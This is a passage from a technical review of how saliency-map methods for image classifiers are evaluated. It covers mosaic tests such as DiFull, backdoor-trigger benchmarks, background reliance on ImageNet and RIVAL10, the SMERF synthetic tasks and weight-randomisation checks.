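For both variants, Rao and colleagues put two images of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners and computed the map for one of them. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will highlight both images, and it scores 0.5 if it divides the total attribution equally between them.

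### Results by method and layer

Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet-18 on 2×2 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. They computed the maps at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM at the last layer, where it explains only the final step of the computation, while the input gradient explains the whole network. To apply any method at a later layer, Rao and colleagues treated the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing and enlarged the resulting map to the mosaic's size.

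The paper presents the scores as plots. The table summarises them for both networks, except where it names one.

| Method | Grid pointing game, input | Grid pointing game, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Close to chance | Only slightly concentrated in the right cell (VGG11) | Near perfect |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Close to chance | Very good, similar to Grad-CAM | Near perfect |
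| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Very good | Very poor at the input; worse at the last layer than in the grid pointing game |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Very poor | Better, but poor on about half the maps (VGG11) | Same pattern as Grad-CAM |
| Occlusion | Mixed | Good | Near perfect at the input, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE (random masks) | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over Integrated Gradients in the grid pointing game comes from the layer at which it is applied. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each value by its gradient, all score about the same. The longer version of the study found that, in seven networks, the latter two methods improve steadily from early layers to late ones, while Grad-CAM does poorly except near the last layer.

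DiFull reveals a definite error in Grad-CAM, which gives each pattern in the feature map a single weight for the whole mosaic. If the top left and bottom right images both show butterflies, the same patterns are strong in both, so the saliency map highlights both butterflies even though only one can affect the score. A box test would probably miss this, because the second butterfly is also an object of the right class.

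The gradient methods get near-perfect DiFull scores without having to rank any pixel inside the cell correctly, because the derivative of the class score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. RISE fails because it credits a disconnected pixel whenever a random mask reveals it together with useful pixels. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per map and got similar results with 6,000 in a smaller trial. DiPart gave almost the same results as DiFull, with a little leakage at the borders.

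The longer version also tests layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well in the grid pointing game at all layers. However, its score can change greatly with the parameter that controls how strongly it favours positive contributions. The best setting passes back only positive contributions in most of the network, which suits a score that counts only positive values.

For CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues used VGG11 without its last two convolutional layers. They computed 4,000 maps per method on 2×2 mosaics and 4,500 on 3×3 mosaics, at the input, the third convolutional layer, and the sixth and last. The pattern was the same as on ImageNet. The gradient methods did well in the grid pointing game only at the last layer but were near perfect on DiFull, while Grad-CAM needed the last layer in all three tests.

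All methods generally did worse on the 3×3 mosaics. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the task being harder, but the lower chance level would reduce the scores even if the maps were equally good.

The small images also cap the scores at the last layer. For the top left cell of a 2×2 mosaic, the best possible map is 1 at all 4×4 positions in the cell and 0 elsewhere. Bilinear interpolation to 64×64 pixels spreads some of the map's total across the cell's borders, which lowers the score to 0.94. For the centre cell of a 3×3 mosaic, which shares sides with four other cells, such a map scores at most 0.88. With 7×7 positions per image, as in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the 2×2 score would be 0.96.

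### What smoothing does to a signed map

Rao and colleagues also got the gradient methods to do well at the input by blurring the maps before discarding negative values. To see why the order matters, suppose one cell has the values 3, −1, 3 and −1, and another has 3, −3, 3 and −3. Discarding the negative values first leaves a total of 6 in each cell, so the first cell's share is 0.5. Averaging within each cell first lets the second cell's positive and negative values cancel out. The averages are then 1 and 0, and the first cell's share is 1.0.

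With a wide enough blur, Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG11. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a blur 129 pixels wide on a 448×448-pixel mosaic, and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18.

Gradient × input improved in the same way on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network around zero and so makes the signs less meaningful. When they added it to VGG11, the benefit of smoothing disappeared there too. A ranking of saliency methods from one network may therefore not apply to another, even if both use the same data.

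### The objection that mosaics are unnatural

A classifier trained on single images may respond to the borders in a four-image mosaic, or to the combination of objects, in ways that it never does with a single image. A faithful map would show those responses too, so a score on mosaics may be a poor measure of map quality on ordinary images.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) set four requirements for a sound test in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. The test should use familiar inputs, leave the network unchanged, provide a correct answer to check against, and use a score that responds to changes in the map. Their main complaint about DiFull and DiPart is that the cells provide only part of the correct answer.

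The objection applies mainly to the grid pointing game and to a lesser extent to DiPart. In DiFull, each image passes through the network alone and gets the same class score as it would outside the mosaic, so the mosaic only adds places where a method can wrongly assign importance.

Another possible answer is to train a network on mosaics, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, did this with 3×3 mosaics of CIFAR-10 images. One image in each mosaic shows a car, plane or bird and determines the label. The other eight come from the remaining seven classes. Part of the network, the focus network, gives each image $x_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The other part classifies the weighted average

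$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{9} \alpha_j x_j$$

The network predicted the correct label for 95.0% of the test mosaics, but gave the highest weight to the label-determining image for only 79.8% of them. So on at least 15% of the mosaics, it predicted the correct label while giving the most weight to an irrelevant image.

This is possible because the average can still contain enough of the relevant image. In a simpler artificial example, the focus network treated one of three classes as background, and the classifier learned to recognise that class from the unusual average this produced. The network had perfect accuracy but focused correctly only about two thirds of the time.

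Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly zero, raised the share of correct focus on CIFAR-10 to 91.4%, with an accuracy of 95.8%. Training a network on mosaics therefore makes them familiar inputs but does not guarantee that it relies on the intended cell. Anyone who uses such a network to grade saliency maps still has to control which parts of the image can affect the class score, as DiFull does.

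### A patch that carries no information

Kim and colleagues replaced the top left 10×10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same random pattern and trained a small convolutional network on the result. Because the patch was identical in every image, it could not help the network distinguish between classes. The network's test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on the original images.

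Kim and colleagues argued that a reasonable saliency method should assign almost no importance to the patch. For each method, they added up the absolute saliency values inside the patch. A uniform map would have 9.8% of its total there. Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input, assigned little importance to the patch. The input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the other methods assigned noticeably more.

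Whether that counts as an error depends on what the map is supposed to show. Suppose a classifier's score is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0.5 in every training image. The value of $x_2$ can't help distinguish the classes, but its gradient is 3, higher than the 2 for $x_1$. The gradient is correct, because changing $x_2$ would change the score more than changing $x_1$ by the same amount. Since $x_2$ never varied during training, the classifier wasn't trained to ignore changes in it.

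A fixed patch can therefore be useless for the task and still affect the score. One can check for this by altering the patch and seeing whether the output changes. One can also use a new random pattern for every training image, so that training penalises the network for reacting to the patch. A method that still highlighted the patch would be harder to defend, though it could be right if the network had not fully learned to ignore the noise.

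The patch test also favours sparse maps, since a blank map would pass perfectly. Rectified Gradient kept only about the top 2% of signals at each layer, so Kim and colleagues made the comparison fairer by removing all but the top 5% of values from the other methods' maps. The test can still only show that a method highlights something it should not. Checking whether a method misses something important requires planting evidence that the network does use.

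### A trigger that decides the prediction

A backdoor trigger is evidence of this kind. The experimenter stamps a small pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears, but still classifies ordinary images mostly as before. When it classifies a stamped photograph of a harvester as a "tench", a kind of fish, the experimenter knows that the trigger caused the error, and the trigger's outline can serve as the true box.

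In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this idea on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. They trained 36 backdoored VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks. Half had a single target class and a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. The trigger was either in the bottom right corner or at a random position.

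For 100 stamped validation images per network, they ran an edge detector on each saliency map and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the detected edges. They computed the IoU of this rectangle with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the rectangle and checked whether the network then predicted the correct class. The table averages their results over the 18 networks of each type.

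| Method | IoU, one target | Correct class restored, one target | IoU, eight targets | Correct class restored, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.46 | 74% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.44 | 82% |
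| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, has the highest IoU for both types of network. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on partly hidden images, restores the correct class most often but has the second-lowest IoU on the networks with eight targets. The two rankings differ because a rectangle that is too large lowers the IoU but still removes the trigger. If the rectangle contains the whole trigger, an IoU of 0.34 means it has about three times the trigger's area.

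The clearest case is Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger in the corner. The IoU was only 0.16, but the correct class returned every time. Grad-CAM's map on that network normally has 7×7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so even a single highlighted cell could have an IoU of at most 0.39 with the trigger. With a 60×60 trigger, the IoU rose to 0.74.

Some of the low scores also come from how Lin and colleagues drew the rectangle. Even if a map marked a 20×20 trigger perfectly, a single stray edge in the opposite corner would stretch the rectangle across almost the whole image and reduce the IoU to about 0.01. The trigger's position also affects the score. Occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. With a 60×60 trigger on VGG-16, Occlusion's IoU was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner but 0.10 when it was placed at random.

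The trigger's outline is also imperfect ground truth. Lin and colleagues found that a network could still predict the target class after they replaced most of the trigger, because the remaining part was enough. A correct map might therefore highlight only part of the trigger, just as it might highlight only a dog's face. For large triggers on VGG-16, the input gradient highlighted mainly the edges. Replacing the edges often failed to restore the correct class, but the network may still have used them, since the rest of the trigger may have been enough on its own.

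Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also object that Lin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. Their own test, BackX, replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest in the stamped image with the corresponding pixels of the clean image and records the network's response. The network was trained on both stamped and clean images, so the complete images at the start and end of this process resemble its training data, but the mixtures in between may resemble it less.

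A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 would be easy to set up. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) already uses triggers there, but to test methods that trace a prediction back to the training images responsible for it. Each class has its own trigger, a 3×3 black-and-white pattern stamped in the bottom right corner, and the stamped images are relabeled as the next class in the list.

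Such a small trigger would put coarse saliency methods at a disadvantage. One cell of a 4×4 map covers 64 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and the trigger covers only 9. If the whole cell had the same value and the rest of the map were zero, the trigger's share of the energy would be 14%. An 8×8 trigger aligned with a cell would remove this disadvantage, but it would hide a sixteenth of the picture.

### From planted evidence to ordinary images

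If a map misses an object box, either the map is wrong or the classifier used something outside the box. DiFull rules out the second explanation because the experimenter has cut off everything outside the cell. A trigger almost rules it out, because the stamped and clean images differ only in the trigger and the network classifies them differently. A map that highlights none of the trigger therefore leaves out what changed the prediction.

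A trigger is compact, looks much the same each time and can decide the prediction almost alone. Evidence in ordinary images is usually more scattered and variable. For example, a network may recognise a deer from its legs, its outline and the grass together, when any two of these would be enough. A method that reliably finds a grey square may still divide the importance among these features incorrectly. DiFull does not test this either, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answer for the pixels inside a cell.

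Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence about what a classifier uses on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Using their 100 masks, they blocked the network's internal activations at either object or background positions, a few at a time in random order. They measured the correct class's lead over its closest rival, averaged over 50 random orders. Blocking object activations reduced the lead more than blocking background activations. This supports the assumption behind the box check for that small network, but only as an average over 100 images, and it does not show how a map should rank the pixels in any one of them.

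## When the classifier relies on more than the object

The box check assumes that a classifier that labels an image correctly does so by using the object. The masks for 100 CIFAR-10 images supported this assumption on average for one small network. Larger studies on ImageNet show that classifiers also use the background, to a degree that depends on the network and the class.

### Four cases for a photograph of a ship

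Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a ship at sea as "ship", and the bounding box surrounds the ship. The classifier may rely on the ship or on the water, and the saliency map may highlight either.

| Classifier relies on | Map highlights | Is the map right? | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Ship | Yes | High |
| Ship | Water | No | Low |
| Water | Ship | No | High |
| Water | Water | Yes | Low |

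In an image of a ship on water, a saliency map that highlights the ship gets a higher box score than one that highlights the water. That ranking is correct if the classifier relies on the ship but wrong if it relies on the water.

If a classifier sometimes relies on the background, a saliency method that correctly shows this can't get a perfect score against bounding boxes. Suppose the classifier relies on the object in 80% of a set of photographs and on the background in the other 20%. A method that always locates what the classifier relied on would score 80% in the pointing game. A program that always finds the object without using the classifier would score 100%. Any method that scores above 80% must be wrong about some of the photographs.

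A classifier may use both the object and the background. If 70% of the evidence for "ship" comes from the ship and 30% from the water, a faithful map has an energy share of 0.7, and a map with a share of 0.95 overstates the ship's role. Nobody can tell which map is better without knowing the true proportion.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) point out in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that people often use saliency maps to discover that a classifier relies on something unexpected. The box score is least reliable in those cases.

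### How much ImageNet classifiers use the background

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used software to fill the gaps with plausible background. Six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

When objects were cut out and placed on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, the networks' accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, though some of that loss may come from the unnatural look of a cut-out. The networks therefore rely mainly on the object, but they also use the background.

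A background can also mislead a network when the object is in full view. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, making about 954,000 composites, and tested 35 networks on them. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with backgrounds from the least similar classes than with backgrounds from the most similar ones.

A box is the wrong standard for some photographs, but these averages don't show which ones. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then sorted photographs individually by comparing a classifier's answers on the original photograph, on the object pasted onto a random background, and on the background with the object's bounding box covered up. For about 35% of the test photographs, the classifier was right on the original but wrong when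 the object had a random background.

That figure is probably too high for a typical ImageNet network. It comes from classifiers trained on only 5,045 photographs per class, and it includes photographs misclassified because of the new background or the editing. To control for editing, Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class. The random ones lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and by 14.3 points for one trained only on the nine classes.

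### RIVAL10: noise on the object and noise around it

If saliency maps reveal background use, networks that use the background more should have maps that overlap the object less. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) tested this by measuring background use and map overlap on the same photographs.

The RIVAL10 dataset consists of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes chosen to match CIFAR-10's. Each class combines two ImageNet classes. For example, "ship" combines ocean liners and container ships, and "deer" combines gazelles and impalas. Paid workers outlined the whole object in each photograph and attributes such as wings and wheels. The outlines are approximate. On test images mixed in with the real work, workers' outlines had an average IoU of 0.745 with reference outlines.

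Moayeri and colleagues took pretrained networks, left their weights unchanged, and added a new final layer to distinguish the ten classes. Every network classified more than 90% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers then added random noise either to the object's pixels or to all the other pixels, ten times at each of seven strengths, for a total of about 350,000 trials per network for each region.

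Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground) and $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background. If the network depends more on the object, noise on the object does more damage and $a_{bg}$ is higher than $a_{fg}$. But the plain difference is hard to compare between networks, because one that tolerates all noise well, or tolerates none, has little room for a difference. With $\bar{a}$ as the average of the two accuracies, relative foreground sensitivity is

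$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\ 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. If $\bar{a}$ is 0.8, the two accuracies can differ by at most 0.4, when one is 1.0 and the other is 0.6. A network with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 therefore has an RFS of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is still 0.2, but the largest possible difference is 1, so the RFS is only 0.2. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the foreground does.

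Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but to very different degrees. Robust (adversarially trained) ResNets had by far the lowest RFS. They also lost more accuracy than most other networks when the background was replaced with plain grey.

The effect of noise also depended on the class. For many photographs of ships and birds, noise on the background lowered the probability of the correct class more than noise on the object did. To find out what the networks were using, the researchers looked at photographs whose Grad-CAM maps were weak on the object compared with the background. These maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. The water in the four cases above is therefore a realistic example of background that a classifier can rely on.

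Moayeri and colleagues then turned each Grad-CAM map into a region by keeping values of at least 0.5, and computed its IoU with the object's outline. The average IoU was similar across networks, although their RFS differed greatly. Four other measures of overlap did not consistently separate the networks either, and the robust ResNets had high overlap despite their low RFS. Someone who judged the networks by these maps would have missed how much more the robust ones depended on the background.

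Noise may not measure reliance directly. If a network relied mainly on a ship's outline, which survives noise, but also on the fine texture of the waves, which noise destroys, then background noise would do more damage even though the outline mattered more. The result for grey backgrounds makes this less likely to be the whole explanation for the robust networks. The size of the two regions could also bias the comparison, since the same noise per pixel adds up to more over a larger area. However, the trends were almost identical when the researchers fixed the total noise instead.

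The study used only one saliency method and ten rather dissimilar classes. The researchers say they cannot predict whether a harder task would make networks use the background more or less.

### Why robust networks may use the background more

In a follow-up, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 robust ResNets and offered an explanation. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of an object feature and a background feature that always have the same value, a weight of 1 on the object feature alone gives the same score as a weight of 0.5 on each.

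The two choices can differ when an attacker can change the features. If the attacker's changes have a total length of at most $\epsilon$ (an $\ell_2$ limit), they can shift the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. This is $\epsilon$ when all the weight is on the object, but $\epsilon\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71\epsilon$ when the classifier splits it equally between object and background. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks therefore favors using the background. If each feature can change by at most $\epsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), the maximum shift is $\epsilon$ either way, so splitting the weight brings no advantage in this example.

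The experiments broadly fit this account. On the nine-class photographs from Xiao and colleagues, nine of the ten networks trained with an $\ell_2$ limit lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. In a noise test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training with an $\ell_2$ limit again made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background, so that result does not depend on RIVAL10's ten classes.

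The noise tests suggest that many robust networks rely less on the object than ordinary networks do, even though Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found that maps for a robust ResNet-50 put more of their total saliency inside ImageNet boxes than maps for an ordinary one. The studies used different saliency methods and images, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they do show that box scores are a poor way to decide which network relies more on the object.

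RIVAL10 could also help with CIFAR-10, because a researcher can shrink its photographs and outlines to 32×32 pixels. The two datasets would still differ. For example, half the images in RIVAL10's horse class are of zebras, and a CIFAR-10 classifier that has seen few zebras might fail on them for reasons unrelated to the background.

### Object evidence in background positions

The four cases assume that a bright spot on the water means the classifier is using the water. That is not always true of maps computed from a network's internal layers, because the network may have moved information from one position to another.

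*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) examined this in five ImageNet networks. Each network turns the image into a 7×7 grid of feature vectors, averages them, and applies a linear layer to the average to get the class scores. Applying that layer to each cell separately gives local scores whose average is the whole-image score. For a single class, these local scores are essentially a class activation map.

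Karjauv instead compared all 1,000 classes within each cell and recorded the highest-scoring one, which gave a grid of 49 local predictions. He laid the ILSVRC boxes over this grid and treated every cell that touched a box as part of the object. He then repeated the test once with everything inside the boxes hidden and once with everything outside them hidden.

Two of the models in the table, Swin and MaxViT, use attention, which lets distant positions exchange information. The other three are convolutional networks. Each of the last three columns gives the share of images in which the true class won at least one cell of that column's kind.

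| Network | Share of object cells won by the true class | In an object cell | In a background cell | In a background cell, object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 44.0% | 93.7% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.7% | 94.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% | 94.7% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 75.2% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 77.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

For Swin, the true class scored highest in a background cell in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% once the object was hidden. So in more than half of the images, the true class scored highest in the background only because the object was visible elsewhere. For ResNet-50, the figure fell much less, from 34.5% to 28.7%.

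The difference comes from attention layers, where each cell adds a weighted mixture of other cells' vectors to its own. If a ship cell has a large weight in a water cell's mixture, the water cell's vector will contain evidence of the ship. Convolution also combines positions, but only nearby ones in each layer.

In a simplified example, a grid has one ship cell with a score of 10 for "ship" and one water cell with a score of 0. The image's score is the average, 5. If an attention layer replaces each cell with the average of the two, both cells have a score of 5 and the image's score is unchanged. The energy share of the ship's cell falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although all the evidence still comes from the ship. Covering the ship would reduce both cells to 0.

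A map outside the box may therefore still reflect the object. It correctly shows where the evidence is in the final grid, but not which pixels the evidence came from. Bersch and colleagues saw a similar spread in ViT-B/16, another vision transformer. When the model recognised an object with strong support, evidence for the object covered most of the last layer's grid, including positions over the background. So low box scores for last-layer maps of transformers are weak evidence that the network uses the background. Two better tests are covering the object and using a saliency method that traces the score back to the pixels.

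Hiding everything outside the boxes made little difference to the object cells. The share in which the true class ranked first went from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin and from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50. The networks can evidently recognise most of these objects without their surroundings, which supports the box check's assumption, but they may still use the surroundings when they are visible.

Classifiers can recognize some classes from the surroundings alone. With the ball hidden, "basketball" was still the top class in a background cell in 96% of Swin's basketball photographs, which Karjauv attributes to the players and the court. The results for bearskin hats were the same, apparently because of the military uniforms. A map that highlights the players may well show correctly what such a network relies on, but it scores badly against a box around the ball. Basketball boxes cover about 2% of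 the image on average, so these photographs easily pass the size limits that researchers use to make the box check harder.

The figures with the object hidden call for some caution because an image counts if just one of its 49 cells has the true class, and every cell is assigned one of the 1,000 classes, as there is no "background" class. Covering the object may also create evidence for its class. When garden spiders were hidden, the share of images in which at least one of ResNet-50's background cells had the true class rose from 33.3% to 66.7%.

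In one of these photographs, the cells on the web were originally classified as "spider web", and they kept that class after Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator. When he placed the same covering on the edited picture, some of them switched to "garden spider". Changing the covering's colour made no difference. At least in this photograph, the covering itself triggered the class, so part of ResNet-50's 28.7% may be unrelated to natural backgrounds.

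### Classifiers whose reasoning is known

Researchers have to infer what the classifier uses in natural photographs. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar avoid this with SMERF, a set of artificial tasks designed so that the classifier's reasoning is known in advance. SMERF extends the idea behind planted triggers to rules that involve several objects.

SMERF starts from the example of a classifier that has to recognise a baseball bat. The classifier might rely on the bat, or on a player and a glove. In SMERF, a letter (A or B) stands for the bat, a small white square for the player and a large white square for the glove. These objects appear at random positions on a black background of 64×64 pixels. There are 12 possible combinations, since the letter can be A, B or absent and each square can be present or absent.

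A rule assigns labels to the combinations, and a network learns the rule from thousands of examples. The researchers used two simple rules, which depend on one object, and five complex ones, which depend on several. Four of the seven show the range:

| Type | Rule for the label | What a correct map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 for the letter B, 0 for A | The letter |
| Simple | 1 if the large square is present, otherwise 0 | The large square, if present |
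| Complex | 1 if both squares are present, otherwise 0 | Both squares, if both are present |
| Complex | With the large square, 1 if the small square is also present; without it, 1 if the letter is B | The square or squares, or the letter, depending on the image |

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar checked whether a network had learned the rule by testing it on new images of every combination. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% for every combination and close to 100% for most. They could also see which objects changed the prediction, because they could generate images that differed in only one object.

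They scored each map by the share of its energy on the relevant objects and counted a share above 0.5 as a success. On the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5. The exceptions were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. These averages include some failures, because adding an irrelevant object drew part of the saliency towards it even though the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination under both simple rules.

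On the complex rules, the share on relevant objects fell for every method. It averaged only about 0.5 for Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, and fell further for Grad-CAM. Only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, and only for one of the five. Integrated Gradients maps highlighted nearly every object in the image whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

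One failure reproduces the case of the ship and the water. Under the last rule in the table, an image with the large square and the letter B but no small square has the label 0, and changing the letter would not change the label. A correct map therefore highlights the large square. Of the 15 method versions tested, 13 got their lowest score on this combination, and most put more of their total saliency on the letter than on the square. The letter stands for the bat, so scoring with a box around the supposed object of interest would have rewarded these maps.

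A little of the saliency on the letter may be correct. Changing the letter does not change the predicted label in the tests, but it could still move the underlying score slightly. Such a small effect is unlikely to explain maps that give the letter more saliency than the square that decides the label.

A more general concern is that the images, white shapes on black, are much simpler than photographs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. The worst results got worse, and every method scored far below 0.5 on its hardest combination, even for the simple rules. Scores also fell from simple to complex rules with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

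A box around the labelled object is the correct ground truth only for the rule that depends on the letter alone. Most methods do reasonably well on that rule, which is consistent with their good results in ordinary box tests. If a classifier of natural photographs follows a more complex rule, those results are little evidence of how well the maps explain it.

### Using occlusion to choose the images

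These objections to box scoring apply only to classifiers that use the background. If an experiment has shown that a classifier depends on the object in a given photograph, then a map that mostly highlights background pixels is wrong, and the box is fair evidence against it. For this to hold, the experiment has to meet several conditions.

It has to cover each photograph and each classifier separately, because an average over a dataset says nothing about one ship. It also has to hide both regions in turn. If hiding the object changes the prediction, the classifier needs something in the box, but it may need the water as well. The two results together give four outcomes:

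| Prediction with only the object visible | Prediction with only the background visible | Is the box a fair standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Yes, the object is enough and the background is not |
| Changed | Unchanged | No, the background is enough and the object is not |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unclear, because either is enough |
| Changed | Changed | No, the classifier needs both, or the editing disrupted it |

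Probabilities give a finer test than the top prediction alone. Suppose a classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 on the original photograph. If the probability is 0.90 with only the ship visible and 0.05 with only the water visible, the photograph clearly qualifies. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, the top prediction might still be "ship" with only the ship visible, but the water evidently affects the classifier's output. The researcher should set the cutoffs for these probabilities before seeing any saliency scores.

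As in the deletion test, the result depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the smallest set of pixels that lets a network recognise a class. Over ten images, the average probability of the class was 0.934 when the other pixels were blurred and 0.682 when they were replaced with grey. For one photograph of a spaniel, it fell from 0.932 to 0.341. The comparison favours blur because the method chose the pixels using blur, but the spaniel shows that a photograph could pass the check with one filling and fail with another. A careful check would use several fillings and keep only the photographs that give the same result with all of them.

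The shape of the covering can itself be a clue, as in the garden spider example. Painting in a plausible background avoids a visible rectangle, but Bersch and colleagues found that automatic painting often left traces of the object or produced implausible structures. They manually chose the area to remove and inspected every result.

A control for the editing is also necessary. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) excludes a classifier if its number of correct answers differs by more than eight between the 800 originals and 800 check images. This works for averages, but 20 new mistakes and 20 new correct answers would cancel out. To decide which individual photographs qualify, a researcher could also hide a region of the same size and shape that contains only background, and require the prediction to stay the same.

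Hiding a ship's bounding box tests whether the classifier relies on the contents of the box, which may include water around the ship. A segmentation mask gives a more precise answer because it covers only the ship. But the ship's wake and reflection lie outside the mask and may extend beyond the box, so they can reveal the ship even after the researcher has covered it.

Choosing photographs with a check that hides parts of the image can also favour some saliency methods. Occlusion maps and RISE hide parts of the image too, so they are more likely than gradient methods to agree with the check, especially if they fill the hidden parts the same way. The researcher can reduce this advantage by using a different filling for the check.

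A paper that selects photographs this way should report how many remain, in total and by class. The 35% that Xiao and colleagues found is not an estimate of how many photographs the check would remove, because a classifier that fails on a random background may still recognise the object alone. The check would probably remove most of the basketballs and many of the ships. Scores on the remaining photographs could not show whether a saliency method detects a classifier's reliance on players or water.

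## Whether high box scores go with faithful and useful maps

If a classifier has been shown to rely on the object in a photograph, a low box score counts against the map. A high score is harder to interpret. Before researchers scored maps against boxes, they mostly judged them by eye, and if a map highlighted the dog, they tended to conclude that the network used the dog. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias, since the network may be using something else, and notes that the pointing game made the same visual check systematic. To find out whether maps with high box scores are also faithful or useful, researchers can put the same maps through tests that do not involve boxes, or give them to people and see whether they help.

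### Maps that keep their shape when the weights change

Adebayo and colleagues, and later Sixt and colleagues (2020), found that some methods' maps keep much of their structure when the network's weights are randomised. *Playing the network backward* repeats this weight-randomisation test on newer methods, using 565 photographs from ImageNet-S, and also scores the maps against that dataset's object masks.

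The paper's method, the Routing Game, sends importance from the output back to the pixels along the network's connections, and the importance passes from one of two players to the other at each negative weight. With its default settings, the method is equivalent to a standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The table compares it with established methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP adapts LRP to attention layers. KernelSHAP divides the picture into about 80 patches of similar colour and hides them in many combinations. The last column is the rank correlation between the pixels' absolute values before and after randomisation, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

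| Method on ViT-B/16 | Energy share inside the mask | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.411 | −0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.458 | 0.272 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.131 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.124 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.027 |
| Routing Game, default settings | 0.509 | 0.454 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 0.450 |

In the randomisation test, the maps from the method that fits the masks best change less than those of any established method. Tuning for localisation does not seem to be the cause, because the method's default version fits the masks much less well and its maps change just as little. LRP-γ also localises well, but its maps change almost completely. A high localisation score therefore does not predict how much a method's maps will change in the test.

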